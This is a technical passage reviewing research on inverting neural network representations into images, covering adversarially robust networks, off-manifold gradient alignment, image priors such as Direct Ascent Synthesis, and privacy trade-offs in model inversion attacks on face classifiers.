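Engstrom and colleagues matched the features just before the final layer, using 10,000 gradient steps and no image prior. They let the image move up to 1,000 units from its starting point, which is effectively no limit, since two images can be at most 388 units apart in pixel space.

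When the search started from an unrelated photograph and used a standard network, the final image often still looked like that photograph, even though the image's representation nearly matched the target's. With a robust network, the final image matched the target's main features, though not every detail, from several different starting points. Searches from Gaussian noise also produced images that resembled the target for robust networks but not for standard ones.

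The robust network's inversions also resembled targets from outside its training classes, including structured random patterns and photographs from ImageNet classes that Restricted ImageNet leaves out. Its features must therefore hold general visual information beyond what it needs to tell nine classes apart.

In a further experiment, Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the image could move. For a starting photograph x₁, a target x₂ and a radius r, they computed

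min over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ‖f(x₁ + δ) − f(x₂)‖ / ‖f(x₂)‖

and plotted the result against r. For the standard network, the curve drops close to zero while the image is still near its start. For the robust network, it stays high until r is far larger than the ε used in training. Adversarial training only asks for stability within ε of each training image, so its effect on the representation reaches well beyond what the objective requires. Even at small radii, where the robust network's match was poor, the images already showed visible features of the target.

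They also averaged the representations of two photographs and inverted the result. With a robust network, this gave plausible intermediate images, without the double-exposure effect of averaging pixels.

The evidence of realism in these experiments is mainly visual, from rows of example images. The curve is quantitative, but it measures distance from the starting point, not from the data manifold. Feather and colleagues later collected human judgements of metamers in recognition tests.

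### How much of the original comes back

*Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues, 2021) measured how well the original photograph could be recovered from a network's features. The researchers mostly trained decoders instead of searching over pixels. They used the same decoder design for standard and robust features, so any difference should come from the features. When the decoders were trained with a pixel loss alone, robust AlexNet features gave roughly 40% lower squared pixel error than standard ones. The advantage also appeared with VGG-16 and with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

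They then trained five AlexNets against attacks of increasing size, and a decoder for each network. PSNR measures pixel error in decibels, SSIM compares local structure, and LPIPS compares the images' activations in a trained network.

| Attack size in training | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered photographs | 53.7% | 49.9% | 43.8% | 39.8% | 36.3% |
| PSNR (higher is better) | 13.1 | 14.4 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 15.6 |
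| SSIM (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.657 | 0.625 | 0.614 | 0.629 | 0.644 |

All four robust networks beat the standard one, but two of the three measures are best at a moderate attack size.

Rojas-Gomez and colleagues also ran the gradient search of Engstrom and colleagues on a robust AlexNet. The resulting images had a PSNR of 16.7, better than the 15.1 of a decoder for standard features, but their SSIM was only 0.18, against the decoder's 0.31, and their LPIPS was also worse. Gradient inversion of a robust network can get the broad distribution of light and colour right and still have poor local structure.

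### Gradients that lie along the manifold

The gradient of a robust classifier's output with respect to the pixels often traces the object in the picture, while a standard classifier's gradient looks like noise. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) attributes this to *off-manifold robustness*, meaning that the network's output changes less when the input moves off the data manifold than when it moves along it.

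Let f be the network's output for one class, u a small random change to the image, and u_off the part of u perpendicular to the manifold. They define relative off-manifold robustness through the ratio

ρ = E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²]

For small changes, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately ∇f·u. If each coordinate of u has variance σ², the average of its square is σ²‖∇f‖². A perpendicular change meets only the perpendicular part of the gradient, ∇_off f, so

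ρ = ‖∇_off f‖² / ‖∇f‖²

It follows algebraically that a small ρ means the gradient lies almost entirely along the manifold. The substantive claim is that robust training makes ρ small. This is surprising at first because the attacks used in training can go in any direction.

Their main argument for the claim uses a simpler kind of robust training, which adds a penalty on ‖∇f‖². By Pythagoras, the penalty splits into a part along the manifold and a part off it. Separating the classes requires some gradient along the manifold, so shrinking that part eventually reduces accuracy. The off-manifold part doesn't help classify real images, so training can shrink it without reducing accuracy on them.

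The linear unit from the discussion of adversarial examples shows the size of the effect. Its weights had a component of length 0.085 along the data and a leftover component w_⊥ of length about 1. Inputs were in units of a pixel's standard deviation, 0.25, so an attack with ε = 3 has length 12. This attack lowers a photograph's score by about 12, from 5 to −7. If training removes w_⊥, the same attack lowers the score by only about 1, to 4, and the scores of real photographs don't change.

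Srinivas and colleagues also argue from the best possible classifier, which knows the exact distribution of images in every class. The gradient of its log probability for class i is

∇log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇log p(x | j)

They assume that each term lies along the manifold, which would mean the total does too. But the densities exist off the manifold only if one adds noise, and their gradients there point largely back towards it. Stanczuk and colleagues use this fact to count normal directions. The total still lies along the manifold if all classes share one, because the component pointing back towards it is then the same in every term and cancels, but it may not cancel if each class has its own manifold.

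The theory also predicts that the best classifier's gradient is nonzero only in the parts of an image that bear on its class, which Srinivas and colleagues call the *signal manifold*. If the background doesn't help tell cats from dogs, for example, the gradient there is zero. An inversion that followed this gradient would draw the animal and leave the background as it started, so even perfect alignment wouldn't produce a complete photograph. Intermediate features can hold more information than the class scores, which may be why Engstrom and colleagues recovered whole scenes.

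### Three regimes of robustness

To test the claim, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 using several robustness methods, including gradient penalties, random noise and adversarial attacks, each at many strengths. They estimated the data manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 128 numbers and rebuilds it, and found the manifold's 128 tangent directions at each image. They then measured how much the classifier's output changed after random steps along these directions and perpendicular to them.

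They also needed a number for how natural a gradient looks. They compared it, using LPIPS, with the corresponding gradient of the log density from a diffusion model, which stands in for the gradient of the best possible classifier. The results fell into three regimes:

| Regime | Response off the manifold | Response along the manifold | Accuracy | Gradient resembles the diffusion model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
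| Weak robustness | High | Normal | High | Little |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | Normal | High | Most |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Low | Falls steeply | Less again |

The same rise and fall appeared on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. In the excessive regime, the network is insensitive to changes in real content, so its gradients contain less information about that content. The moderate optimum that Rojas-Gomez and colleagues found for two of their measures fits this pattern, though they measured something different.

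Most of the gradient can lie off the manifold even when the response is lower off the manifold than along it. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 coordinates, so the 128 estimated tangent directions leave 2,944 perpendicular ones, 23 times as many. If steps of equal length produce equal responses in both sets of directions, about 96% of the gradient's squared length is off the manifold. For half of it to lie along the manifold, the response to tangent steps must be nearly five times the response to perpendicular steps.

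Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge they have no rigorous proof that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness. Their experiments concern class outputs near real images. Applying the theory to inversion is therefore an inference, because inversion combines the gradients of many features and a search from noise starts far from any photograph.

### What robustness does to the fibre

Adversarial training leaves the minimum dimension of the fibre unchanged, but it changes where the fibre lies in relation to other images.

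Suppose a change of length r to the pixels can move the representation by at most Lr. If the representations of the start and the target are a distance D apart, every exact match lies at least D/L from the start. With D = 10 and L = 5, a match could be only 2 units away, which would be invisible. With L = 0.1, the nearest match is at least 100 units away. A low L therefore removes the nearby false matches that Sabour and colleagues exploited. (Dividing every feature by 100 would lower L without moving any fibre, but D would shrink equally. This is why Engstrom and colleagues divided by the length of the target representation.)

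This isn't enough for realism, because it only bounds the distance from the start, so it allows false matches that are far from both the start and the manifold. For example, the network for the circle in three dimensions was f(a, b, c) = a, whose gradient is (1, 0, 0). At x₀ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), 64% of the gradient's squared length lies along the circle, so ρ is 0.36 and the network responds more along the circle than off it. But the search from a random start ended about 2.03 from the circle, because f doesn't depend on c, so the search never moved c towards zero.

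Off-manifold robustness generally makes inversion worse at removing off-manifold noise from the starting image. In the linear case, a network with ρ = 0 adds nothing unnatural to the image, but it also leaves all of that noise in place. Robustness can explain why an inversion contains fewer unnatural patterns and more of the target's content, but it doesn't by itself explain why inversions that start from Gaussian noise are recognisable. For that, either the new content must outweigh the remaining noise, or the network's gradients must respond to noise when the image is far from the data.

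### Are robust networks merely smoother?

A simpler explanation is that robust networks respond mainly to low frequencies, the gradual changes of brightness and colour across an image, and ignore fine detail. Photographs also vary mostly at low frequencies, so inverting such a network would give more natural images even if its gradients matched the data manifold in no other way.

The network that averaged 8 × 8 blocks of pixels is an extreme case. If its inversion started from a photograph, the result would take on the coarse layout of the target and keep only the fine detail of the starting photograph. This would work equally well for unfamiliar objects and random patterns, because block averages describe any image. This explanation therefore predicts several of Engstrom and colleagues' results.

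The CIFAR-10 test by Srinivas and colleagues can't rule this out either, because a network that only ignored fine-grained noise would pass it. Random steps in 2,944 of the 3,072 directions look much like white noise, whereas steps along an autoencoder's surface are probably much smoother.

A result from Rojas-Gomez and colleagues also suggests this. They enlarged photographs up to tenfold, which makes them smoother, and reconstructed them with the same decoders. PSNR rose from 17.2 to 24.0 for robust features and fell from 15.1 to 13.1 for standard ones. But a convolutional network also produces about 100 times as many feature values for an image ten times as wide and high, so smoothness may not fully explain the improvement.

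Other evidence suggests that smoothness isn't the full explanation. In experiments by Feather and colleagues, a smoothness penalty didn't make a standard network's inversions as recognisable as a robust network's. Engstrom and colleagues made a similar comparison for activation maximisation, which searches for an image that maximises a single feature. They randomly shifted and rotated the image during the search, which suppresses fine patterns, but a standard VGG16 still gave less recognisable pictures than a robust network without this treatment.

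The most direct evidence comes from another experiment by Srinivas and colleagues. They placed a letter A above or below each MNIST digit and added noise to either the digit or the letter. The letter was the same in every image, so it gave no information about the class. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the relative difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. The noise has similar frequencies in both places, so a general preference for smoothness can't explain this result. However, the experiment used one artificial dataset and tested class outputs.

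Adversarially trained networks probably give more realistic inversions partly because they rely more on low frequencies and partly because they respond selectively to meaningful structure. To separate these effects, one could filter a standard network's gradients to match the mix of frequencies in an adversarially trained network's gradients, then test whether people recognise the two sets of inversions equally well.

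### Robustness and privacy

If robust features make inversion easier, they may also make it easier to reconstruct private training data. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, studied attacks that search through a generative model for a face that a classifier assigns to a chosen person. The generator therefore supplies much of the realism. Across three defences, the researchers could predict the attacks' success from the classifier's accuracy with and without small adversarial changes to its input (R² of about 0.95).

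One experiment reversed adversarial training to test whether its link to realistic inversions is causal. An extra term in the loss rewarded the network for following small perturbations towards a wrong class, which favours predictive patterns that people can't see. The experiment used ten ResNet-152 networks, five of them trained with this term. A separate network identified the right person in 6.5% of the reconstructions from those five, compared with 84% from the other five.

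The same researchers, Smith, Torp and Breuer, later extended the work to defences that had seemed to escape the trade-off. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), they compared 13 kinds of training, including ordinary training, adversarial training at two strengths, and nine methods designed to hinder or study inversion. They used each kind with two architectures and two datasets of celebrity faces, for a total of 52 networks.

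The evaluation added two versions of the attack to the usual one, with a different loss and a tenfold higher learning rate. It also scored the same reconstructed faces with two evaluators, one trained normally and one adversarially. The table gives the share of faces that each evaluator assigned to the right person, for ResNet-152 networks trained on the FaceScrub dataset. "Best attack" means the highest score from any of the three versions.

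| Network under attack | Usual attack, standard evaluator | Usual attack, robust evaluator | Best attack, standard evaluator | Best attack, robust evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.3% | 46.3% | 96.9% | 76.4% |
| Adversarial training, ε = 0.01 | 67.6% | 93.4% | 84.2% | 97.0% |
| Adversarial training, ε = 0.031 | 43.0% | 90.1% | 63.2% | 96.0% |

Robust networks look safer than ordinary ones under the standard evaluator but more exposed under the robust evaluator. Smith and colleagues treat neither result as the truth. Each evaluator may give higher scores to faces built from the kind of features it uses, and human judges would be a better test. A third measure, the distance to real photographs of the person as measured by another face-recognition network, puts the weaker form of adversarial training ahead of ordinary training under the usual attack but behind it under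 the best attack.

The changes to the attack raised its success rate against NegLS, a defence that disrupts the gradients the attacker uses, from 10.5% to 69.2% under the standard evaluator. Much of the defence's apparent protection was therefore due to a failed search. Feather and colleagues guarded against the same mistake by checking how well their metamers matched.

Smith and colleagues measured the trade-off by fitting a regression on 16 networks to predict leakage from accuracy with and without small adversarial attacks. They then tested it on 32 other networks. When leakage was measured with the usual attack and the standard evaluator, the regression had a pseudo-R² (roughly, the share of variation explained) of 0.598. With the best attacks and the robust evaluator, the pseudo-R² rose to 0.740 and the typical error fell from 0.28 to 0.16. Part of this improvement comes from choosing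 an evaluator that gives robust networks high scores, so the regression is weaker evidence for the trade-off than the experiment that reversed adversarial training.

The study also measured how far the attack's gradients lay along the generator's surface, using a score from Peng and colleagues that is 1 for a gradient entirely along the surface and 0 for one perpendicular to it. On FaceScrub with ResNet-152, the average was 0.14 for ordinary training and 0.42 for the weaker adversarial training. Squaring these averages gives the approximate share of each gradient's squared length that lies along the surface, about 2% and 18%. The increase supports the geometric explanation, but the score's pseudo-R² for predicting leakage on new networks was only 0.085, far lower than that of robustness. Even for the robust network, most of the gradient points away from the faces the generator can produce,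 and a search over raw pixels could follow it.

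## How far can simple image statistics make inversions realistic?

Simple statistics can remove most of the static from an inverted image and sometimes make its content recognisable. But they can't distinguish a photograph from a cloudy texture with the same statistics. Unlike adversarial training, methods that use them change the search rather than the network, so they work with any network that has gradients. Most of these methods rely on how much of a photograph's contrast is in coarse versus fine detail.

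### The spectrum of natural images

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a direction, an amplitude, a frequency f (the number of cycles across the image), and a phase (which sets where its light and dark bands fall). The power spectrum gives the average squared amplitude at each frequency. For photographs, it falls roughly as 1/f². In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) treat this falloff as a sign that a generated image is natural.

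In an image 224 pixels wide, the finest wave has 112 cycles and alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next. The top octave, or doubling of frequency, runs from 56 to 112 cycles. Waves of frequency f lie on a ring of circumference 2πf in frequency space, so there are more of them at high frequencies. White noise gives every wave the same average power, so the top octave's share of the power equals its share of the waves:

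(112² − 56²) / 112² = 75%

In a 1/f² image, the power on the ring at frequency f is proportional to 2πf × 1/f² = 2π/f. Adding this up from any frequency to its double gives 2π ln 2, so every octave holds the same power. There are log₂ 112 ≈ 6.8 octaves between 1 and 112 cycles, so the top one holds 1/6.8, or about 15%, of the power. Both figures leave out the corners of the frequency grid. We would expect equal power in every octave if photographs have the same statistics at every scale, because zooming in only moves the content of each octave into its neighbour.

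Shrinking the image to 28 × 28 pixels keeps waves of up to 14 cycles across the image. These hold about 56% of the power in an image whose power falls as 1/f², but only 1.6% of the power in white noise. This is why the earlier network that averaged 8 × 8 blocks gave a recognisable thumbnail, although it measured no more of the image than a network with random rows.

### Penalties on the pixels

Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalty on extreme pixel values raises each pixel's distance from a middle value to a high power and sums the results, so ordinary values cost little. Their penalty on differences between neighbours is called total variation. In its squared form it is

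R(x) = Σ [(x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))²]

where i and j number the rows and columns. At each step, the gradient of this penalty moves every pixel towards the average of its four neighbours, which blurs the image slightly. The gradient of the distance term puts back whatever detail the representation needs.

The difference between neighbouring pixels in a wave of frequency f is roughly proportional to f, so the squared total variation penalty grows roughly as f². The penalty for a wave of 56 cycles is about 2,500 times that for a wave of one cycle with the same amplitude. Assuming that images are Gaussian noise with a 1/f² spectrum gives the same penalty. Squared total variation therefore encodes the spectrum of photographs, but it contains no information about edges or objects.

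This helps explain why the penalties gave only a modest gain in human recognition when Feather and colleagues added them to a standard network's inversions. A smoothness penalty also doesn't stop a search from exploiting changes that people can't see. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* describes a search that started from AI-generated paintings and moved their CLIP embeddings along the main direction of variation in a collection of paintings. The search penalised the total variation of the change and limited its size. In the four cases with published figures, no pixel value changed by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet one painting's coordinate along that direction rose from 0.03 to 0.43. The size limit guaranteed a small change, but the result shows that a change this small and smooth can move an embedding that far.

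### Searching in other coordinates

A penalty trades off against matching the target. Another approach is to write the image as a function of other variables, x = g(z), and run gradient descent on z instead of the pixels.

Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, tested a version that they take from Olah and colleagues (2017). Here z contains Fourier coefficients for three uncorrelated colour channels. Each step does the following:

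1. Turn the coefficients into pixels with an inverse Fourier transform.
2. Mix the channels to restore the usual correlations between red, green and blue, and squash the values into the range from 0 to 1.
3. Shift the image at random by up to one pixel, which is called jitter.
4. Compare the network's activations with the target, backpropagate the error to z and update z with the Adam optimiser.

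Optimizing an image's Fourier coefficients instead of its pixels doesn't by itself change the result of plain gradient descent, because the transform only rotates the space of images and gradient descent takes the same steps in rotated coordinates. Adam behaves differently because it scales the step for each coefficient instead of each pixel, so a few strong high-frequency gradients can't dominate the search. It is also common to divide each coefficient z by its frequency f, so that equal steps in z produce waves whose power falls as 1/f².

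Herdt and colleagues inverted four layers of a ResNet-50 for 500 pictures of wild animals' faces. They passed each result through a second network and measured the cosine similarity between its activations and those of the original picture.

| ResNet-50 layer group | ResNet34 test, no prior | ResNet34 test, Fourier and jitter | VGG19 test, no prior | VGG19 test, Fourier and jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
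| 1 (earliest) | 0.974 | 0.933 | 0.722 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.670 | 0.711 |
| 3 | 0.762 | 0.840 | 0.492 | 0.651 |
| 4 (latest) | 0.341 | 0.697 | 0.153 | 0.428 |

The prior helps most at late layers, where the representation constrains the image least. At the second group, it helps according to one test network but not the other. Herdt and colleagues attribute this kind of discrepancy to how the networks shrink their inputs. Both ResNets contain layers that use only every second position in each direction, so three quarters of the positions receive no gradient there and the inverted image acquires grid-like noise. A test network with the same design is partly insensitive to this noise, whereas VGG19 shrinks its inputs differently. The noise appears even when the network is untrained, so some unnatural patterns in inversions come from the network's architecture rather than from training.

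The *deep image prior* uses an untrained convolutional network as g. The network's input is a fixed block of random numbers, and the search adjusts its weights until the image it outputs has the target representation. The method uses no photographs. Because each weight affects the whole image and the layers combine nearby values, the network produces smooth shapes and repeated textures more readily than static. Onoo and colleagues chose it over a pretrained generative model to suppress fine artefacts without bringing in content from that model's training data.

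### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker's method, Direct Ascent Synthesis, writes the image as a sum of components at many resolutions, from a single coloured pixel up to 224 × 224:

x = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ resize(P_r))

P_r is a component of r × r pixels, "resize" enlarges it to full size, and tanh keeps the result between 0 and 1. The target is the CLIP embedding of a text description or a photograph. At each step, the method:

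1. Enlarges and adds the components. The actual canvas is 336 × 336, to leave room for shifts.
2. Makes 32 copies, shifts each by up to 56 pixels horizontally and vertically, crops them to 224 × 224 and adds pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.
3. Computes the cosine similarity between each copy's embedding and the target in three CLIP models, and averages the gradients.
4. Updates all the components at once.

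A run takes 100 steps of stochastic gradient descent, which Fort and Whitaker say needs only seconds on one graphics processor.

The shifts and noise probably matter because they disrupt fragile patterns. These CLIP models divide an image into squares of 32 pixels, and a pattern that works only when aligned with the squares loses its effect when the image shifts. The noise moves each copy about 78 units in pixel space, compared with 3 units for the attacks in Engstrom and colleagues' adversarial training. A change must therefore work across a large neighbourhood of images to score well on average.

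The results include recognisable volcanoes, street scenes and national flags. Fort and Whitaker report that inverting a photograph's embedding, which has only 512 numbers, recovers the main elements, colours and layout, while details vary between runs. They support this with example images but no scores. For text targets, some of the visual quality comes from extra prompts. One pushes the image away from "Optical Character Recognition", because the search otherwise tends to write the description into the picture, and others push it towards the look of high-quality computer graphics.

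The ablation compares three pictures. Optimising the pixels directly gives a noise-like pattern. Adding the shifts, noise and three models gives some structure but no coherent scene, and then adding the sum of resolutions gives a natural-looking image. There is no picture for the sum of resolutions alone, so the ablation doesn't show how well it works without the other additions. Fort and Whitaker say that it needs the shifts and noise, but that one CLIP model is enough and the other two improve the image only marginally. They also found that some CLIP models gave particularly bad images for no obvious reason, so the prior can't compensate for every network's gradients.

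### Why summing resolutions changes the result

The sum of resolutions can represent any image, because the 224 × 224 component can do so alone. The sum affects the inversion by changing the gradient.

Let U_r be the matrix that enlarges component r to full size, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full image. Leaving tanh aside, the gradient for component r is U_rᵀg. A step of size η in every component then changes the image by

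−η Σ U_r U_rᵀ g = −ηMg

where M is the sum of all the matrices U_r U_rᵀ. Enlarging copies each coarse pixel over a block of (224/r)² full-size pixels, and the transpose adds up the gradient over that block. If g is smooth at that scale, U_r U_rᵀ therefore multiplies it by (224/r)². A component can carry a wave of f cycles only if it has at least 2f pixels in each direction, so the total gain at frequency f is approximately

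G(f) = Σ (224/r)², summed from r = 2f to r = 224

With every resolution from 1 to 224 included, the gain is about 2,350 at 10 cycles, 280 at 50 cycles and 28 at 100 cycles. It falls roughly as 1/f over the lower frequencies and faster near the top. The search therefore changes coarse structure substantially before it changes fine detail much.

In a linear network, this also determines where the search ends. Every step lies in the row space of the network's matrix A multiplied by M. From a start s and with target y, the search converges to

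x_end = s + MAᵀ(AMAᵀ)⁻¹(y − As)

Multiplying both sides by A gives y, so the image lies on the same fibre as before. Ordinary gradient descent finds the point on the fibre closest to the start. This search instead finds the point on the fibre that minimises the sum over f of (change at f)² / G(f), which penalises fine changes more than coarse ones.

For example, suppose a network computes a + b, where a is the amplitude of a coarse wave and b that of a fine one, and the target is 1. From (0, 0), gradient descent ends at (0.5, 0.5). If the coarse wave's gain is 100 times the fine wave's, it ends at about (0.99, 0.01). Both images match the target exactly, but only the first contains obvious fine-grained noise. Any noise in the starting image that doesn't change the network's output would still survive, so it makes sense to start from plain grey.

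The same reasoning applies to the other parametrisations. The deep image prior also multiplies the gradient by such a matrix, built from the untrained network's Jacobian, though this matrix changes with the weights.

The choice of resolutions may directly produce much of the 1/f² power spectrum of a generated image, which Fort and Whitaker present as evidence that the search finds natural solutions. If the network's gradient is as strong at high frequencies as at low ones, multiplying it by the 1/f gain derived above gives a pattern with a 1/f² power spectrum. Using only resolutions that double each time would make the gain fall as 1/f² and the power as 1/f⁴.

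### Natural-looking images without robustness

The idea came from a defence against adversarial examples. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) trained classifiers on several copies of each image at once, at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4, with random noise and shifts. They also combined predictions from many layers of the network using CrossMax, a rule that limits the influence of any single layer. They reported that, without adversarial training, ensembles of three such models still correctly classified about 72% of CIFAR-10 images and 48% of CIFAR-100 images (a similar collection with 100 classes) under a standard set of attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 levels. As a by-product, they found that writing an attack as a sum of resolutions gave images that people could interpret.

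One hypothesis is that a model whose adversarial examples usually look interpretable to people will also be robust. If this were true, a realistic inversion would be evidence that the network is robust.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found otherwise in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They reproduced robust accuracies of 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under the standard attacks, using the published code. They showed that the randomness and CrossMax prevented these attacks from getting useful gradients. Their attack replaced CrossMax with a simple average, averaged the gradient over many random draws, and applied the resulting images to the original model. This reduced robust accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

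These figures correct an error in the first version of the evaluation. Each of up to 20 rounds measured its limit from the previous round's result instead of the original image, so the changes could reach 160 levels instead of 8, as Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. With the limit enforced, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the model. He also showed two successfully attacked images to a lecture audience, who agreed with the model's wrong answers when choosing from a short list of classes. Two images are too few to establish how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their adversarial changes were interpretable.

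The defence's gradients still visibly follow the target class. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier defence, ME-Net, also combined interpretable gradients with weak robustness. Adversarial training tends to make gradients more natural, but a network can have natural-looking gradients without being robust.

### Inverting a concept in a vision-language model

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) used Direct Ascent Synthesis to invert the representation of a word, such as "Jupiter", at a chosen layer of Gemma 3 4B, a model that processes both text and images. Starting from a grey image, they searched for an image whose representation pointed in the same direction as the word's. This is a harder target than a photograph's representation, because no natural image is guaranteed to match it.

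The experiment covered more than 100 concepts at seven layers. Another model, GPT-5, was given each image and its category and asked what the image showed. At layer 1, it recognised more than half of the animals, about half of the activities and about 70% of the seasons, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four seasons. It almost never recognised famous people or nationalities. Without the category, it reliably recognised only animals.

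Wybitul and colleagues say that many of the images GPT-5 recognised would not be easy for people to recognise. Some contain the written word instead of a picture of the thing. By the human test of realism, then, the prior often failed, even where it produced images that another model could identify. (The study shares one author with Direct Ascent Synthesis and another with the critical evaluation of the defence.)

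Recognition collapsed at layers 15 and 20. A separate test with photographs of apples and oranges may explain why. At roughly layers 15 to 22, the representations of the words "apple" and "orange" were more similar to those of white noise than to those of any photograph. At such layers, matching the target more closely can make an image less natural, so a prior that favors natural images has to work against the target. InternVL 3 8B, a different vision-language model, showed no such collapse, so this may be specific to Gemma.

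### A natural spectrum is not enough

Phase scrambling tests whether the right power spectrum is enough to make an image realistic. It keeps the amplitude of every wave in a photograph and replaces the phases with random ones. The new image has the same power spectrum as the photograph, but it looks like clouds or smoke. An edge appears only where waves of many frequencies line up, and random phases destroy this alignment.

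Nearly all typical photographs have a roughly 1/f² spectrum, but having one is far from enough to make an image realistic. Fixing all the Fourier amplitudes of a 224 × 224 colour photograph leaves about 75,000 phases free. The images that share those amplitudes therefore form a set of about 75,000 dimensions, while nearest-neighbour estimates of the data manifold's dimension are at most 43. Requiring the images to match 2,048 features as well would normally still leave about 73,000 dimensions.

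In a successful inversion, the prior influences how strong the waves are, and the network's gradients must supply most of the phases. The recognisable images from Direct Ascent Synthesis suggest that CLIP's gradients carry phase information. CLIP also seems well suited to a prior that favours coarse structure, because a search can get much of its match from coarse waves. In the study of human and AI-generated paintings, halving the resolution, which removes the top octave, left embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the originals. At 48 × 48 pixels, the similarity was still 0.72 for the AI-generated paintings and 0.67 for the human ones.

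However, coarse structure and summary statistics don't determine the embedding. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* also tried to predict where a painting lies along CLIP's two main directions from wavelet measurements averaged over the whole image. These measure how strong patterns are at several scales and orientations, and how those patterns occur together, so they contain more information than a power spectrum. A linear model explained at most 41% of the variation along one direction and 49% along the other, and a small neural network explained about 60% of each.

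### How much does the prior supply?

If most of the detail in a clear reconstruction comes from the prior, the reconstruction is weak evidence of what the representation contains. Onoo and colleagues' experiments with noisy features provide a way to measure the prior's contribution. They used the deep image prior to invert the features of 64 ImageNet photographs, and counted a photograph as recovered if its pixels correlated above 0.9 with those of the reconstruction. The *representation size* is the largest amount of noise that still allows recovery, where noise is measured as 1 minus the correlation between the clean and noisy features.

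As a control, they removed the network and used the prior to reproduce a noisy photograph directly, so any recovery comes from the prior alone. Their formula for calibrating the noise, c ≈ 1 − 1/√(1 + σ²/Var), also converts each size c into the ratio of the noise variance, σ², to the variance of the clean features, Var.

| Target | Representation size | Noise variance ÷ clean variance |
|---|---|---|
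| Pixels, no network | 0.32 | 1.2 |
| VGG19, first block | 0.81 | 27 |
| VGG19, second block | 0.78 | 20 |
| VGG19, third block | 0.73 | 13 |
| VGG19, fourth block | 0.40 | 1.8 |
| VGG19, fifth block | 0.11 | 0.26 |

Each block's figure comes from its first layer. The prior alone can recover a photograph from noise slightly stronger than the photograph itself, which is a considerable contribution. But Onoo and colleagues conclude that the prior can't explain the much larger sizes in the lower and middle layers, which they attribute mainly to redundancy.

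A rough calculation supports the idea that the first VGG19 layer and the prior together remove the noise. The layer produces about 21 times as many values as the image has pixels. If these values carried the image's information evenly, averaging over them would reduce the relative noise from 27 to about 1.3, close to what the prior can remove alone. Onoo and colleagues also ran the search directly on pixels, from random starting values, and report that their findings are robust to removing the prior. If this holds for the noisiest targets, the layer must remove more noise than the calculation predicts.

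At the fifth block, the average size is smaller than the pixel control's and varies widely between photographs. The prior can still smooth an image there, but it can't restore content that the representation no longer determines precisely.

Photographs also survived heavy noise in the lower and middle layers of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, but only in the lower layers of CLIP. Inversions of CLIP with the deep image prior often collapsed to a single flat colour. Direct Ascent Synthesis gets recognisable scenes from CLIP's final embedding, so the choice of prior seems to matter a great deal. The comparison is loose, though, because Fort and Whitaker used noise-free targets and judged the results by eye.

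Onoo and colleagues also inverted four images of pure random noise. The representation size of these images was zero at every VGG19 layer, which the researchers interpret as a sign of how the network represents unfamiliar inputs. The prior could also explain the zeros. An untrained convolutional network has difficulty producing noise, so the search might fail to recover a noise image even when the features determine it completely. Inverting the same four images from the first layer without the prior would distinguish between these explanations. If this recovered the noise, the zeros would reflect the prior's bias toward smooth images rather than a property of VGG19.

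## What does a realistic inversion show when a generative model constrains the search?

When a search is limited to images a generator can produce, a realistic result mainly shows that the generator works. Learning about the representation requires checking how closely the image's representation matches the target, and whether a different or meaningless target would have produced an equally realistic image.

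### Searching among a generator's images

A generator G turns a short vector z into an image. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the generator learns to do this by competing with a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. To use a trained generator for inversion, one writes x = G(z) and runs gradient descent on z instead of the pixels:

minimise ‖f(G(z)) − y‖² over z

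Here y is the target representation. Every candidate lies in the generator's range, including the starting image, so there is no static to remove.

The chain rule shows how each step moves the image. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and J_G the generator's Jacobian, with d rows and one column for each of the k coordinates of z. The gradient with respect to z is J_Gᵀg. A step of size η therefore changes z by −ηJ_Gᵀg and changes the image by approximately

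−η J_G J_Gᵀ g

Each column of J_G is the direction in which the image moves when one coordinate of z changes. The columns span the tangent space of the range, and multiplying any vector by J_G gives a weighted sum of them, so the step lies in that space. J_Gᵀ removes any part of g perpendicular to the tangent space. A straight step in image space would still leave a curved range slightly, but the next image is G applied to the new z, so the search stays in the range.

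This constrains the search much more than the hand-made priors do. Summing an image over several resolutions also multiplies the gradient by a matrix, but that matrix only shrinks fine changes. J_G J_Gᵀ has rank at most k, so it leaves at most k directions.

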